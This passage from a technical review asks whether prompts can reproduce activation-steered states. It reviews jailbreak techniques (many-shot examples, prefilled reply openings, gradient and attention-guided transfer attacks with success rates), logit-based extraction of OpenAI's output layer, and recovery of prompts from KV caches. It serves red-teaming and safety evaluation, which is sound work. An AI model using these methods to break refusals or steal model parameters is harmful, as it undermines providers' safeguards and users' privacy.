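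This is about 241 tokens at 1 bit per coordinate, 966 at 4 bits and 3,863 at 16 bits. Prompts of 200 tokens can occupy at most one in $10^{211}$ of the 1-bit cells.

One bit records only the sign of a coordinate, and two random vectors with all the same signs are typically about 50° apart, further than the plateau in GPT-2 extends. The count also works directly with angles. The vectors within an angle $\theta$ of a given one make up roughly $\sin^{4095}\theta$ of all directions, so prompts must be at least about 154 tokens long for every direction to have a prompt within 40° of it, and at least about 610 tokens long for 10°.

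These lengths apply to an arbitrary target. A steered state is not arbitrary, because it starts from the state of a real prompt, and Mishra and colleagues found that this prompt usually remains the nearest one to the steered state. The attacker may also need to control far fewer than 4,096 numbers. If a behaviour depended only on the component along one direction, specifying that component to 16 bits would take less information than the choice of a single token can carry.

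For prompts above the threshold length, there are more prompts than cells, but their states may cluster in a small part of the space and leave most cells empty. Counting can't show where the states fall, so experiments are needed to find out.

### Breaking refusal with many examples

Mishra and colleagues ran such an experiment with long prompts. They first steered a model so that it answered harmful requests, and collected the answers. They then put between 1 and 64 of these request-and-answer pairs before a new harmful request and ran the model without steering. They fed in the same steered answer after the request in both the steered and unsteered runs, so that they could measure the distance between the states at matching positions.

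Llama-3.2-1B kept refusing with up to 16 examples in the prompt and began to answer with 32 and 64. But its internal states were closest to the steered states with no examples, and the distance grew as examples were added. In Qwen, Gemma and a four-bit version of the Llama model, the distance also grew, but only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the examples and the steering vector overcome refusal through different internal mechanisms.

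The behavioural half of this result is weaker than it sounds, because the experiment used ten test requests and counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. In one of the paper's sample replies, after 64 examples, the model no longer refused a request for a program to hack into a network, but it wrote a plan for a social media programme to promote a secure network instead.

Total distance is also a blunt measure of the mechanism. Let $w$ be the shift that steering makes and $u$ the shift that the examples make. The remaining distance satisfies

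$$\lVert w - u \rVert^2 = \lVert w \rVert^2 - 2\,w \cdot u + \lVert u \rVert^2$$

With no examples, $u$ is zero and the distance is the length of the steering vector $w$. Examples that reproduce $w$ in full can still double this distance if they also add an unrelated, perpendicular change twice as long as $w$. A large unrelated change is plausible because dozens of extra exchanges alter the topic, format and length of the context. An evaluator should therefore report the component along the steering direction as well as the total distance. Arditi and colleagues measured this component for their adversarial suffix.

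Mishra and colleagues also tried a few smaller-scale searches. GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve a score, produced an explicit order to comply, which Llama-3.1-8B refused. Llama-3.2-1B could copy a steered answer word for word when the prompt contained it, but its states at those positions still differed from the steered ones. Soft prompts of 1 to 15 vectors did not reproduce the steered answers. Soft prompts can imitate any real tokens of the same length, so that failure may reflect a weak optimiser as much as a limit of the model.

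### Prompts and steering as one kind of evidence

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, argue that examples and steering have more in common. They treat the model as if it assigned a probability to a concept $c$, such as a narcissistic persona, against its absence $c'$. After the model has read the examples $x$, Bayes' rule gives

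$$\log \frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log \frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}$$

On their account, steering changes the first term on the right, the prior odds, while examples add evidence to the second. These effects add, so an attacker could in principle replace some steering with more examples. Behaviour can also change suddenly. At log odds of −4, the probability of the behaviour is 2%. Adding 4 to the log odds raises it to 50%, and adding another 2 raises it to 88%.

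The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five sets of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about personas, using up to 128 examples and a range of steering strengths. The fitted equation predicted the model's probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98. The experiments also included Qwen and Gemma models of similar size.

Mishra and colleagues reply that the equivalence fails inside the model, because steering produces states that no set of examples can. They are right about the states, but the strongest evidence from Bigelow and colleagues concerns probabilities of answers, and two distant states can give the same probabilities. The behavioural claim is more worrying for a defender. If it holds for the behaviour in question, an evaluator could fit the equation to steering and short prompts together, then estimate how many examples would cause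 the behaviour without steering. The estimate would need checking with real long prompts, because a yes-or-no answer about a persona is much simpler than a detailed harmful reply.

### Natural and unnatural steering

If steering puts the model into a state it also enters in ordinary use, a prompt could plausibly do the same. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested this in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* and found one edit that works this way and two steering vectors that apparently do not.

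The researchers first trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to track a position through a series of moves and write down each intermediate result. They then changed one bit of the current position in the model's activations, leaving the written text alone. If the model uses that bit, it should apply the next move to the altered position. It did so in 80% of cases in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits of the same rank in unrelated directions. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed to match. In this case the edit amounts to replacing a value in the model's working notes, which text can presumably also do by stating the other value.

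Ordinary steering gave a different result. Shih and colleagues shuffled the answers in prompts with ten worked examples of a task, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They compared ways to restore the correct answer on 64 new prompts, in one task for each of two models. They measured each method against the improvement from copying in the correct prompt's states at the chosen layer and every later layer.

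| Change to the final token's state | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prompt's states copied at all remaining layers | 100% | 100% |
| Correct prompt's state copied at one layer | 1% | −2% |
| Steering vector scaled to the natural difference | 1% | 2% |
| Steering vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Length of that vector relative to the natural difference | 77 times | 26 times |

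The effective vectors therefore did not recreate the state that the correct prompt produces at that layer. In Qwen, three other structured directions of the same length worked at least as well as the intended one, which suggests that part of the effect came from a large, fairly nonspecific push. In Llama, only the intended direction worked. Shih and colleagues edited a single position and chose settings where steering was strong, so natural states spread over several positions or layers could still explain some of the effect.

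Yet in both tasks a prompt easily produces the steered behaviour, because the correct examples elicit the right answer. A vector 77 times the size of the natural change puts the model in a state very far from the one text produces, but text can still produce the same behaviour. An unnatural steered state is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe from prompts.

Steering can also follow the states that text does produce. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve, the activation manifold, through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop, so steering in a straight line from one day to another cuts across it, and probability jumps between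 days that are not neighbours. Steering along the curve moves probability through the days in order. Over four tasks, with days, months, letters and ages, steering along the curve kept outputs on average 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than steering in a straight line did.

An evaluator could use this to decide which findings justify a more thorough search for prompts. If a finding persists when steering stays on the manifold, the search is more worthwhile because natural states lie nearby. However, the paper fits a curve to tasks with an obvious order, and refusal may not have one. The examples from Shih and colleagues also show that a finding can't be ruled out just because it disappears on the manifold.

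### Reachable outputs

Control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system, offers a way to ask about behaviour without mentioning internal states. Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, treat the prompt as a control input. Given some fixed text $x_0$, they call an output $y$ reachable if a control prompt $u$ of at most $k$ tokens makes it the likeliest continuation:

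$$R_k(x_0) = \{\, y : y = \arg\max_{y'} P(y' \mid u, x_0) \text{ for some } u \text{ with } |u| \leq k \,\}$$

In Falcon and Llama models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, prompts of ten tokens or fewer made the true next token of a Wikipedia passage the most likely one in over 97% of cases. For the 75 tokens that the model already ranked highest, the figure was at least 85%. Some short prompts made even the least likely token the most likely. The percentages are lower bounds because a search can miss a prompt that works. The results also describe models from 2023 and a single output token, and a model can begin a reply in an unusual way and still refuse.

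Sometimes, though, a single token determines the rest of the reply. Mishra and colleagues fixed the first word of the reply to "Here" for 572 harmful requests. In Llama-3-8B, this raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase from 4% to 93%, compared with 99% under steering. In a version of the model trained to withstand changes to its activations, the share was 0% with the fixed word but 91% with steering. Successful steering therefore coincided with an easy text attack of this kind in only one of the two models. The attacker must be able to write the start of the reply, which Anthropic no longer allows for its recent models.

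Later measurements cover larger models and other kinds of text. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how changes of wording make Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B fail on questions. The margin by which the model preferred its original answer and the way its layers transmitted the internal shift towards the response predicted failures, even for kinds of rewording left out of the fit. A small shift in a direction that affects the answer may therefore do more than a large one that leaves the answer unaffected.

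### Running and reporting the search

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds to the evidence for measuring distance and behaviour separately. The study produced 1.4 million steered replies from three small models and counted a reply as a success only if it showed the intended concept and still answered the prompt. Overall, between 11% and 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and method. Success first rose with steering strength, then fell as the replies became incoherent, and the best strength varied greatly between concepts. The size of a change to the activations is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the reply.

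A search for prompts can then go as follows:

1. Record the steered states at the steering layer and at one later layer, at all relevant positions. Record the steered replies and the judge's verdicts on them.
2. Set the tolerance by moving from the steered states towards those of the best candidate prompt until the behaviour disappears.
3. Search within the attacker's template and length limit, with several methods: rewritten requests, many examples, optimised strings. The evaluator may use gradients even if the attacker has none, because the aim at this stage is to learn what text can do.
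4. For each candidate, measure the total distance, the component along the steering direction and the behaviour without steering.
5. Run the same search on targets that text is known to reach, such as the states and replies of hidden prompts. A search that cannot find these says little when it fails on a steered state.

| Distance | Behaviour | Entry in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Within tolerance | Same | A prompt reaches a nearby state with the same effect |
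| Outside tolerance | Same | A prompt causes the behaviour from a different state, so a defence that watches only for the steered state may miss it |
| Within tolerance | Different | The tolerance is too loose, or the comparison left out positions that matter |
| Outside tolerance | Different | The search failed |

The last entry needs the most careful wording. "No prompt can do this" is a claim about every possible prompt, and no practical search covers them all. The entry should list the methods, the number of attempts, the longest prompt, the smallest distance, the success rate on the known targets and the number of requests tested. If a method fails on all ten of ten requests, its true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, and a different method might do better.

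## Accounting for what logits and visible activations reveal

Reading logits or activations does not let an attacker induce any new internal state, but it can make a useful one much easier to find. An evaluator testing which states text can induce may therefore use any feedback to search for prompts, even though an attacker has only the feedback that the product provides.

Let $F_B(A, M)$ be the set of states that an adversary with access $A$ can find with $B$ queries to model $M$. Then

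$$F_B(\text{text}, M) \subseteq F_B(\text{text and logits}, M) \subseteq R(\text{text}, M)$$

The set on the right stays the same whatever the attacker can read. Removing logits from an API makes new attacks harder to find, but a prompt that someone has already found will keep working.

Some APIs that return logits also offer logit bias, which lets a customer add a number to the scores of chosen tokens before the software picks one. A large enough bias can force the reply to start with particular words, much as prefilling does. The resulting states are still text states, but an attacker who could otherwise write only the user's turn can reach more of them. An evaluator should therefore record logit bias as write access, separately from access to logits.

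### What logits show about the final state

A language model's last step is a matrix multiplication. For a final hidden state $h$ of width 4,096 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the logits are

$$z = Wh, \qquad W \in \mathbb{R}^{128{,}000 \times 4{,}096}$$

Each logit vector has 128,000 entries but is a linear combination of the 4,096 columns of $W$, so all logit vectors lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions. For example, in a model with width 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, the rows of $W$ might be (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third logit then always equals the sum of the first two, so every logit vector lies on one plane.

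An attacker can find a model's width from its logits. Suppose the width is 4,096 and the attacker collects the logits for $n$ different prompts as the columns of a matrix $Q$. Then $Q = WH$, where $W$ is the model's output matrix and the columns of $H$ are the final states, so the rank of $Q$ cannot exceed 4,096. Each new prompt normally raises the rank by one until it reaches that limit, after which each new column is a linear combination of earlier ones. Rounding errors slightly obscure the rank, so the attacker computes the singular value decomposition $Q = U \Sigma V^{\top}$, whose singular values measure how much $Q$ varies in each direction. The width is the number of singular values before they drop sharply.

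The same calculation gives $\tilde{W} = U\Sigma = WG$, where $G$ is an unknown invertible matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and the attacker has kept only the large singular values. For any new response $z$,

$$\tilde{W}^{+} z = G^{-1} h$$

where $\tilde{W}^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. The attacker thus obtains the final state up to a linear change of coordinates. Averages and differences survive such a change, so someone with enough full logit vectors could compute a difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts at the final state. They could not write it back into the model, and the states at earlier layers would remain hidden.

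*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) explains how normalisation can narrow the uncertainty further. Most models scale the final state to a fixed length before multiplying by $W$, so the states lie on a sphere and the logits on an ellipsoid. Fitting the ellipsoid leaves only an unknown rotation, which preserves lengths and angles. No amount of logit data can remove this rotation, because rotating every state and adjusting $W$ to match leaves the logits unchanged.

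In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) carried out the fit on a model with one million parameters and a width of 64, but they consider the method infeasible for large production models. The number of queries grows slightly faster than the cube of the width, which is about 69 billion at a width of 4,096, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of the width.

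### Extracting a layer from OpenAI's models

In early 2024 two groups showed that attackers could do part of this through a commercial API. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested the method on six open models. They recovered the width of five to within one or two dimensions. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, because its states effectively used only 757 dimensions. With OpenAI's permission, they then attacked its production models.

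| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of extracting $W$, up to $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Recovered, but withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Recovered, but withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only the top five tokens, but a customer could use logit bias to push any token into the top five, read its log-probability, and correct for the bias. This took 0.25 queries per logit, compared with 3.7 to 10 for methods that used logit bias without log-probabilities. At 0.25 queries per logit, finding a width of 4,096 would take about 4.2 million queries, and extracting the whole matrix for a 128,000-token vocabulary would take about 131 million.

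Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently made the same discovery in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. For under $1,000, they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and faulty outputs would inflate the count. They also showed that once an attacker knows the subspace, any 4,096 suitable logits determine the other 123,904, so each new full output takes about 1,024 queries instead of 32,000. One person could find the subspace and publish it for others to use.

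Google and then OpenAI restricted requests that combine log-probabilities with logit bias. The researchers' companion post, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), dates OpenAI's change to 3 March 2024 and says the change makes the attack much more expensive but not impossible. Anthropic's API did not offer logit bias, so it was never vulnerable. Adding noise to the logits protects the width less than it protects the matrix. In Khilar's toy model, noise as large as the logits still left the width visible, while the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

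Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to a second one. Khilar gives one reason why extending it is hard. In another toy model, an attacker could change 87.5% of the parameters in one matrix below the last layer without altering any output, so no number of queries could reveal their values. Logits therefore matter to a safety finding mainly as feedback for a search.

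OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* confirms that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not provide that feedback. It gives no reason, so the restriction may not be a security measure. Older models can differ. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained first-token log-probabilities from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but no usable ones from the other closed services it tried.

### Why graded feedback makes a search cheaper

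A lock with six dials has a million combinations, and someone who learns only whether it opened may have to try them all. If the lock also shows how many digits are right, they can turn one dial at a time and need at most 60 tries. Prompts are harder to search this way because the effect of one word depends on the others, but a score still helps an attacker decide which changes to keep.

Suppose one prompt gives a compliant first word a probability of 1%, and a reworded version gives it 2%. An attacker who sees only replies needs roughly 1,200 samples from each prompt to distinguish them at two standard errors. An attacker who sees log-probabilities needs only one query per prompt, if the API returns that word's score.

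*Auditing the Judge* (2026) puts the usual limit on returned scores at 20 tokens and finds that it makes little difference when a model answers yes or no. Across six combinations of models and tests, at most 7 of 4,883 records had neither word among the returned scores. A model that refuses firmly may rank a compliant opening much lower, and an attacker would then see no progress until that opening entered the top 20. An attacker who can read activations could still measure how much of the refusal direction remained after each attempt, even if the reply and the top scores had not changed.

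*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) measures the benefit in bits. In tests on seven models, the number of queries $N$ that an attack needed was inversely proportional to the information $I$ leaked by each query:

$$N \propto \frac{1}{I}$$

Revealing logits or the model's reasoning added about 0.5 bits of information per query and reduced the median number of queries needed for a jailbreak from thousands to tens. A drop of that size is plausible because a yes-or-no result that is "yes" once in a thousand attempts carries about 0.011 bits. Adding 0.5 bits gives each query about 45 times as much information, which would reduce 2,000 queries to about 45.

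An evaluator should not treat the higher figure as the minimum for every attacker who sees only text, because replies can also give graded feedback. Some refusals are firmer than others, and the attacker can ask another model to score how firm each one is.

### Searching on an open stand-in model

An attacker can also do most of the search on an open-weights model that stands in for the closed one. They have full access to the stand-in, including gradients, which estimate how each possible token change would affect the chance of a desired reply. They then send the finished text to the closed model. Removing logits from the closed model's API does not prevent this, because the search does not use them.

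The cost depends on how often text from the stand-in also works on the target. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) calls this probability $\alpha$, for a stand-in that generates candidate prompts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ prompts works is

$$1 - (1 - \alpha)^N$$

When $\alpha$ is 1%, trying 100 prompts gives a 63% chance of at least one success, and trying 300 gives 95%. If no prompt works on the target, $\alpha$ is zero and even a perfect search on the stand-in will fail.

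Measured transfer rates vary widely. The table combines results from two 2026 papers. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* hid malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads, while *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* used direct harmful requests. GCG is a common method that uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap.

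| Type of attack | Method | Stand-in | Target | Success on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions | GCG | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B | 24.4–29.6% |
| Hidden instructions | GCG | Qwen3-4B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9–7.7% |
| Harmful requests | GCG | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 2.0% |
| Harmful requests | GCG | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.7% |
| Harmful requests | Attention-guided | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | 64.0% |
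| Harmful requests | Attention-guided | Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% |

The rates for hidden instructions were measured on 20 pairs of tasks where the attack had already succeeded against the stand-in, so they overstate how often an attack would work from the start. They still suggest that a model from the same family makes a much better stand-in. A company that releases a small open model and sells a larger closed one should therefore include the open model in its tests.

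The choice of method matters at least as much. An evaluator who tried only GCG would have found o4-mini almost immune, although another method using the same stand-in succeeded on nearly two thirds of requests. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025) found a similar gap when attacks were transferred to Llama 3.1. A gradient method's success rate fell from 58.6% to 5.55%, while an activation-guided method's fell from 71.6% to 44.4%. The methods also differ in other ways, so the activations may not explain the whole gap. None of these results covers the models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released in late 2026.

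Prompts optimised for ordinary tasks do not transfer well between models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested every pairing of 11 models and found that a prompt tuned for one lowered another's accuracy by 1.4% on average. This may be because each model makes different mistakes. A stand-in that resembles the target on ordinary tasks may not be a good one for attacks, so an evaluator has to measure directly how well attacks transfer.

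### Recovering other people's prompts

Visible states can cause harm even if the model behaves perfectly, because an attacker can use them to learn what someone else typed. SIPIT recovers a prompt from these states, which Nikolaou and colleagues say an attacker might obtain through a leaked cache, a shared inference pipeline, or an API that exposes them.

The KV cache stores two vectors per layer, a key and a value, for each token the server has processed, so that the server does not need to recompute them for every new token. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) points out that each entry corresponds to one of the user's tokens, and describes three ways to reconstruct the input from the cache. The paper assumes that the adversary is the company running the model, in a service designed to keep prompts secret even from that company. According to *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*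 (2026), one layer's cache is enough to reconstruct the input.

A defence called KV-Cloak scrambles the cache with a reversible matrix operation. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) cites its developers' finding that reconstructions became no better than random noise, with a negligible loss of accuracy. KV-Cloak protects the stored vectors but may not hide whether the server reused them. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* describes PromptPeek, an attack in which an ordinary customer reconstructs other users' prompts. Changes in the order in which the server handles requests show the attacker whether a guess matched a prompt already in the cache. An attacker with only text access may therefore learn about stored states that the API never displays.

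Logits can leak prompts too. If the rank of $W$ equals the width, different final states always give different logits, so a full set of logits identifies the prompt in principle. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) studies an attacker trying to recover a hidden prompt, such as a developer's standing instructions. For a model of width $D$, the attacker reads the log-probabilities of $D$ fixed tokens at each step of the reply. These are enough because, by the low-rank argument, the rest of the vocabulary adds almost no new information.

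When a finding concerns refusal, a leaked system prompt also helps the attacker's search, because the attacker can reproduce the developer's template on a stand-in model. The evaluator should record the leak as a separate finding, since fixing the refusal would not protect the prompt.

### Recording the search

The record should include how many queries the search used, what feedback the evaluator saw after each one, and whether the result held once that feedback was removed. It should count queries to the target and to any stand-in separately, because the provider can limit or monitor only queries to the target. The description of the feedback should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the search, such as "log-probabilities of the top 20 tokens at the first position of the reply" rather than "logits".

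To test the effect of removing feedback, the evaluator has to rerun the whole search without logits. Resending the successful prompt without requesting logits does not test this, because the logits never affected the model. Both searches should use the same model version and, where possible, the same method, starting prompts and query limit. Full logits can help check the version. Finlayson and colleagues found that an output from one training checkpoint of a small model did not fit the output subspace of the checkpoint before or after it. If the outputs change but the subspace does not, the provider may have changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model.

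A completed record might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Search | Feedback from the target | Queries to the target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, with logits | Top-20 log-probabilities, first token | 80 | Working prompt found |
| Direct, replies only | Full text of replies | 5,000 | None found |
| Prepared on an open model | Full text of replies | 40 | Working prompt found |

Removing logits would not be enough to deal with the finding, though the first two rows alone would suggest otherwise. The third row shows that an attacker with text access and a suitable open model would need only 40 queries to the target.

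## Testing an adversary who can write embeddings or activations

Writing embeddings or activations lets an attacker induce many more internal states, while reading logits or activations adds none. An attacker who chooses the input vector at every position can put a typical transformer into any state at any one layer. Attackers who can write at only some positions, or whose input first passes through an image encoder, have less control, and an evaluator has to measure how much they have.

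### Choosing every input vector

A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, proved that transformers with pre-layer normalisation are surjective when the attacker can choose the input vectors freely. In this common design, each step normalises its input, transforms it, and adds the result to the residual stream:

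$$g(x) = x + f(N(x))$$

Here $N$ is the normalisation and $f$ is the attention or MLP step. Normalisation produces vectors of bounded length and $f$ is continuous, so the added part $f(N(x))$ has length at most some number $M$. In one dimension, the result follows because $x + f(N(x))$ is continuous and runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so it takes every value in between.

The proof for more dimensions uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem: any continuous function from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it is. To find an input that produces a chosen output $y$, define

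$$F(x) = y - f(N(x))$$

Every value of $F$ lies within $M$ of $y$, so $F$ maps the ball of radius $\lVert y \rVert + M$ into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, $F$ has a fixed point $x^* = y - f(N(x^*))$, and rearranging gives $g(x^*) = y$. For a sequence, the same argument works on the concatenated vectors of all positions. For a whole transformer, we apply the argument one step at a time, working backwards from the desired final states.

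Unlike the theorems about text, this one involves no probabilities. It holds for every setting of the weights, provided that each step adds a continuous and bounded amount. Llama's simpler normalisation, RMSNorm, meets this condition. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, do not meet it in general, because a tiny change in the input can switch a token to a different sub-network, so the proof would have to be extended to cover them. The theorem also requires the residual connection. Jiang and Haghtalab show that for many settings of the weights, attention alone leaves whole regions of outputs unreachable.

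The same bounds show that the theorem depends little on what the model has learned. Summing them over all layers gives a constant $C$ such that each position's final state lies within $C$ of its input vector. Suppose $C$ is 100 and the attacker writes a vector of length 10,000. The final state then points within about 0.6° of the direction the attacker chose, so the attacker has almost written the output directly, whatever the layers computed.

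Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that safety training alone cannot rule out any output, and that developers should not rely on it without also filtering the model's outputs. This follows for an attacker who can choose any vectors. But even a function that returns its input unchanged is surjective, as they point out, so the theorem can't be used to distinguish a well-trained model from a badly trained one.

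### Making GPT-2 produce a given sentence

Jiang and Haghtalab also tested the result on GPT-2. They took 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, years after GPT-2's training, and 25 strings of random words. For each text, they searched for input vectors whose final states decode to exactly that text. A state depends only on its own position and earlier ones, so they could solve for one vector at a time from left to right. They used 200 steps of gradient descent for each vector. The search succeeded for all 45 texts, including a 37-word news sentence, and took about ten seconds per token.

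In this experiment the attacker supplied one vector for each token of the output, and the model produced the sentence in a single pass rather than writing a reply to a prompt. The attacker had to know the sentence beforehand, so the method can make a model repeat dangerous instructions but cannot extract instructions the attacker does not have. On copyright, Jiang and Haghtalab similarly conclude that a model's ability to output a text from unusual inputs is poor evidence that the text was in its training data. An evaluator who optimises vectors towards a harmful target should check whether the reply contains anything that was not in the target.

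An attacker may need to force only a short opening, such as "Sure, here is", after which the model writes the rest. Jiang and Haghtalab use this to connect surjectivity with ordinary jailbreaks, but their theorem does not cover that case because the model generates the continuation.

### How this fits with the impossibility result for text

Mishra and colleagues proved that almost surely no prompt produces a steered state, whereas Jiang and Haghtalab proved that some sequence of input vectors does. Both can be true because prompts supply only finitely many of the possible sequences of input vectors, so the vectors that reproduce a steered state almost surely differ from the embeddings of every prompt.

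An attacker who writes every embedding can exactly copy steering at a single layer. Once the states at that layer match at all positions, the later layers compute the same results, since those states are their only input. Erasing a direction at every layer is harder to copy because the attacker chooses only one vector per position, which is enough to match one layer but generally not all of them. Matching the last layer is still enough to produce the same next-token probabilities.

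Replies restrict the attacker further, because a normal server turns each generated token into its fixed embedding. Jiang and Haghtalab analyse a simplified version in which the model feeds its final state back in as the next input vector. The second final state must then lie within $C$ of the first, so the attacker cannot produce many pairs of states, whatever vectors they choose for the prompt. With ordinary tokens, the same bound keeps each new final state within $C$ of the input token's embedding.

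This is a weak protection, because $C$ may be large enough to allow every token in the vocabulary. An attacker might also get around it if the server accepts vectors with each request. The attacker can ask for one token at a time and rewrite the vectors for the reply so far, which restores control over every position.

### Writing only a prefix

Often the attacker can add some vectors but cannot change the rest of the input. Consider one attention head at a content position, meaning one the attacker does not write. Let $a_j$ be the unnormalised attention score of content token $j$ and $v_j$ its value vector, and let $b_m$ and $u_m$ be the same quantities for the vectors of a soft prefix. The head's output is

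$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j + \sum_m b_m u_m}{\sum_j a_j + \sum_m b_m}$$

If $\lambda$ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix, $\lambda = \sum_m b_m / (\sum_j a_j + \sum_m b_m)$, this becomes

$$o = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j} + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_m b_m u_m}{\sum_m b_m}$$

The first fraction is the output the head would have given without the prefix, and the second is attention over the prefix alone. In a single layer, the prefix can therefore weaken the content's contribution and add its own, but it cannot change how the head divides attention among the content tokens. If three content tokens receive 60%, 30% and 10% of the attention, a prefix with $\lambda = 0.8$ reduces these shares to 12%, 6% and 2%. Unlike a prefix in one layer, fine-tuning could make the last token receive the most attention.

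Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023), in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning*, used this to build a task that no soft prompt can learn, however long it is. The task has two examples that end in the same token, so attention over the prefix gives that token the same vector $p$ in both. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the head's outputs without the prefix, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ the outputs that the two correct answers require. Then

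$$p = c_1 + \frac{t_1 - c_1}{\lambda_1} = c_2 + \frac{t_2 - c_2}{\lambda_2}$$

The vector $p$ must lie on both the ray from $c_1$ through $t_1$ and the ray from $c_2$ through $t_2$. In a high-dimensional space, it is easy to choose examples whose rays never meet. This argument applies when each correct answer corresponds to only one attention output, which is true if the MLP step is invertible.

In experiments with vectors of width 10, lengthening the soft prompt reduced the error only up to a certain length. Training the MLP weights instead brought the error almost to zero, as did LoRA, which learns a small update to the weights. But the limits of soft prompts depend on the model. In the same paper, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues construct a special transformer in which a soft prompt can approximate any function from a broad class, because the prompt selects an entry from a huge built-in table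 of functions.

These results do not contradict Jiang and Haghtalab, who let the attacker write every position for one input. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues instead require one prompt to work for two inputs that the attacker cannot change. An attacker with a single harmful request has the easier task because they can optimise a new prefix for each request.

### The dispute over attention patterns

Petrov and colleagues argued in 2023 that a prefix can only bias an attention layer's output and cannot change its attention pattern. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, accept this for shallow transformers but report that prefixes considerably change the attention patterns of large, deep models. They conclude that fixed attention patterns cannot explain why prefix-tuning performs poorly on such models.

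The two positions are compatible. In the first layer, the prefix leaves the attention ratios between content tokens unchanged but alters the head's output. That output enters the residual stream, so the content tokens have different queries and keys in the second layer, and the ratios can change. Small changes in the scores can have large effects because attention weights depend on them exponentially. Raising the difference between two tokens' scores by 1.6 makes their attention ratio about five times as large.

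Part of the change that Wang, Chen and colleagues measured may still be the simpler effect of $\lambda$. They found larger changes with longer prefixes, which also take more attention away from the content. Comparing only the ratios of attention between content tokens, layer by layer, would separate the two effects.

One proposed explanation for the method's poor performance is a trade-off between prefix and content. If all attention scores were equal, ten prefix vectors would receive 10% of the attention beside 90 content tokens, but only 1% beside 990. A longer prefix has more influence but can leave too little attention for the request. An attacker can choose vectors that attract more attention than average, but each vector must then both attract attention and carry the right content. For an evaluator, this means a prefix tested only on short requests may fail on long ones, and its effect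 may weaken over a long conversation.

The word "prefix" covers two kinds of access. A soft prompt adds vectors only at the input. Prefix-tuning, as Wang, Chen and colleagues describe it, adds trained vectors to the input of every attention layer, which amounts to writing activations throughout the network. The record should state which kind of access the attacker has.

### What soft prompts achieve in practice

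Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, compared soft and ordinary prefixes in models small enough that they could check every ordinary prefix. They trained the networks to predict coin flips, with a new random bias for each sequence. They then looked for a prefix that would make a network predict the next sequence as if it came from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time.

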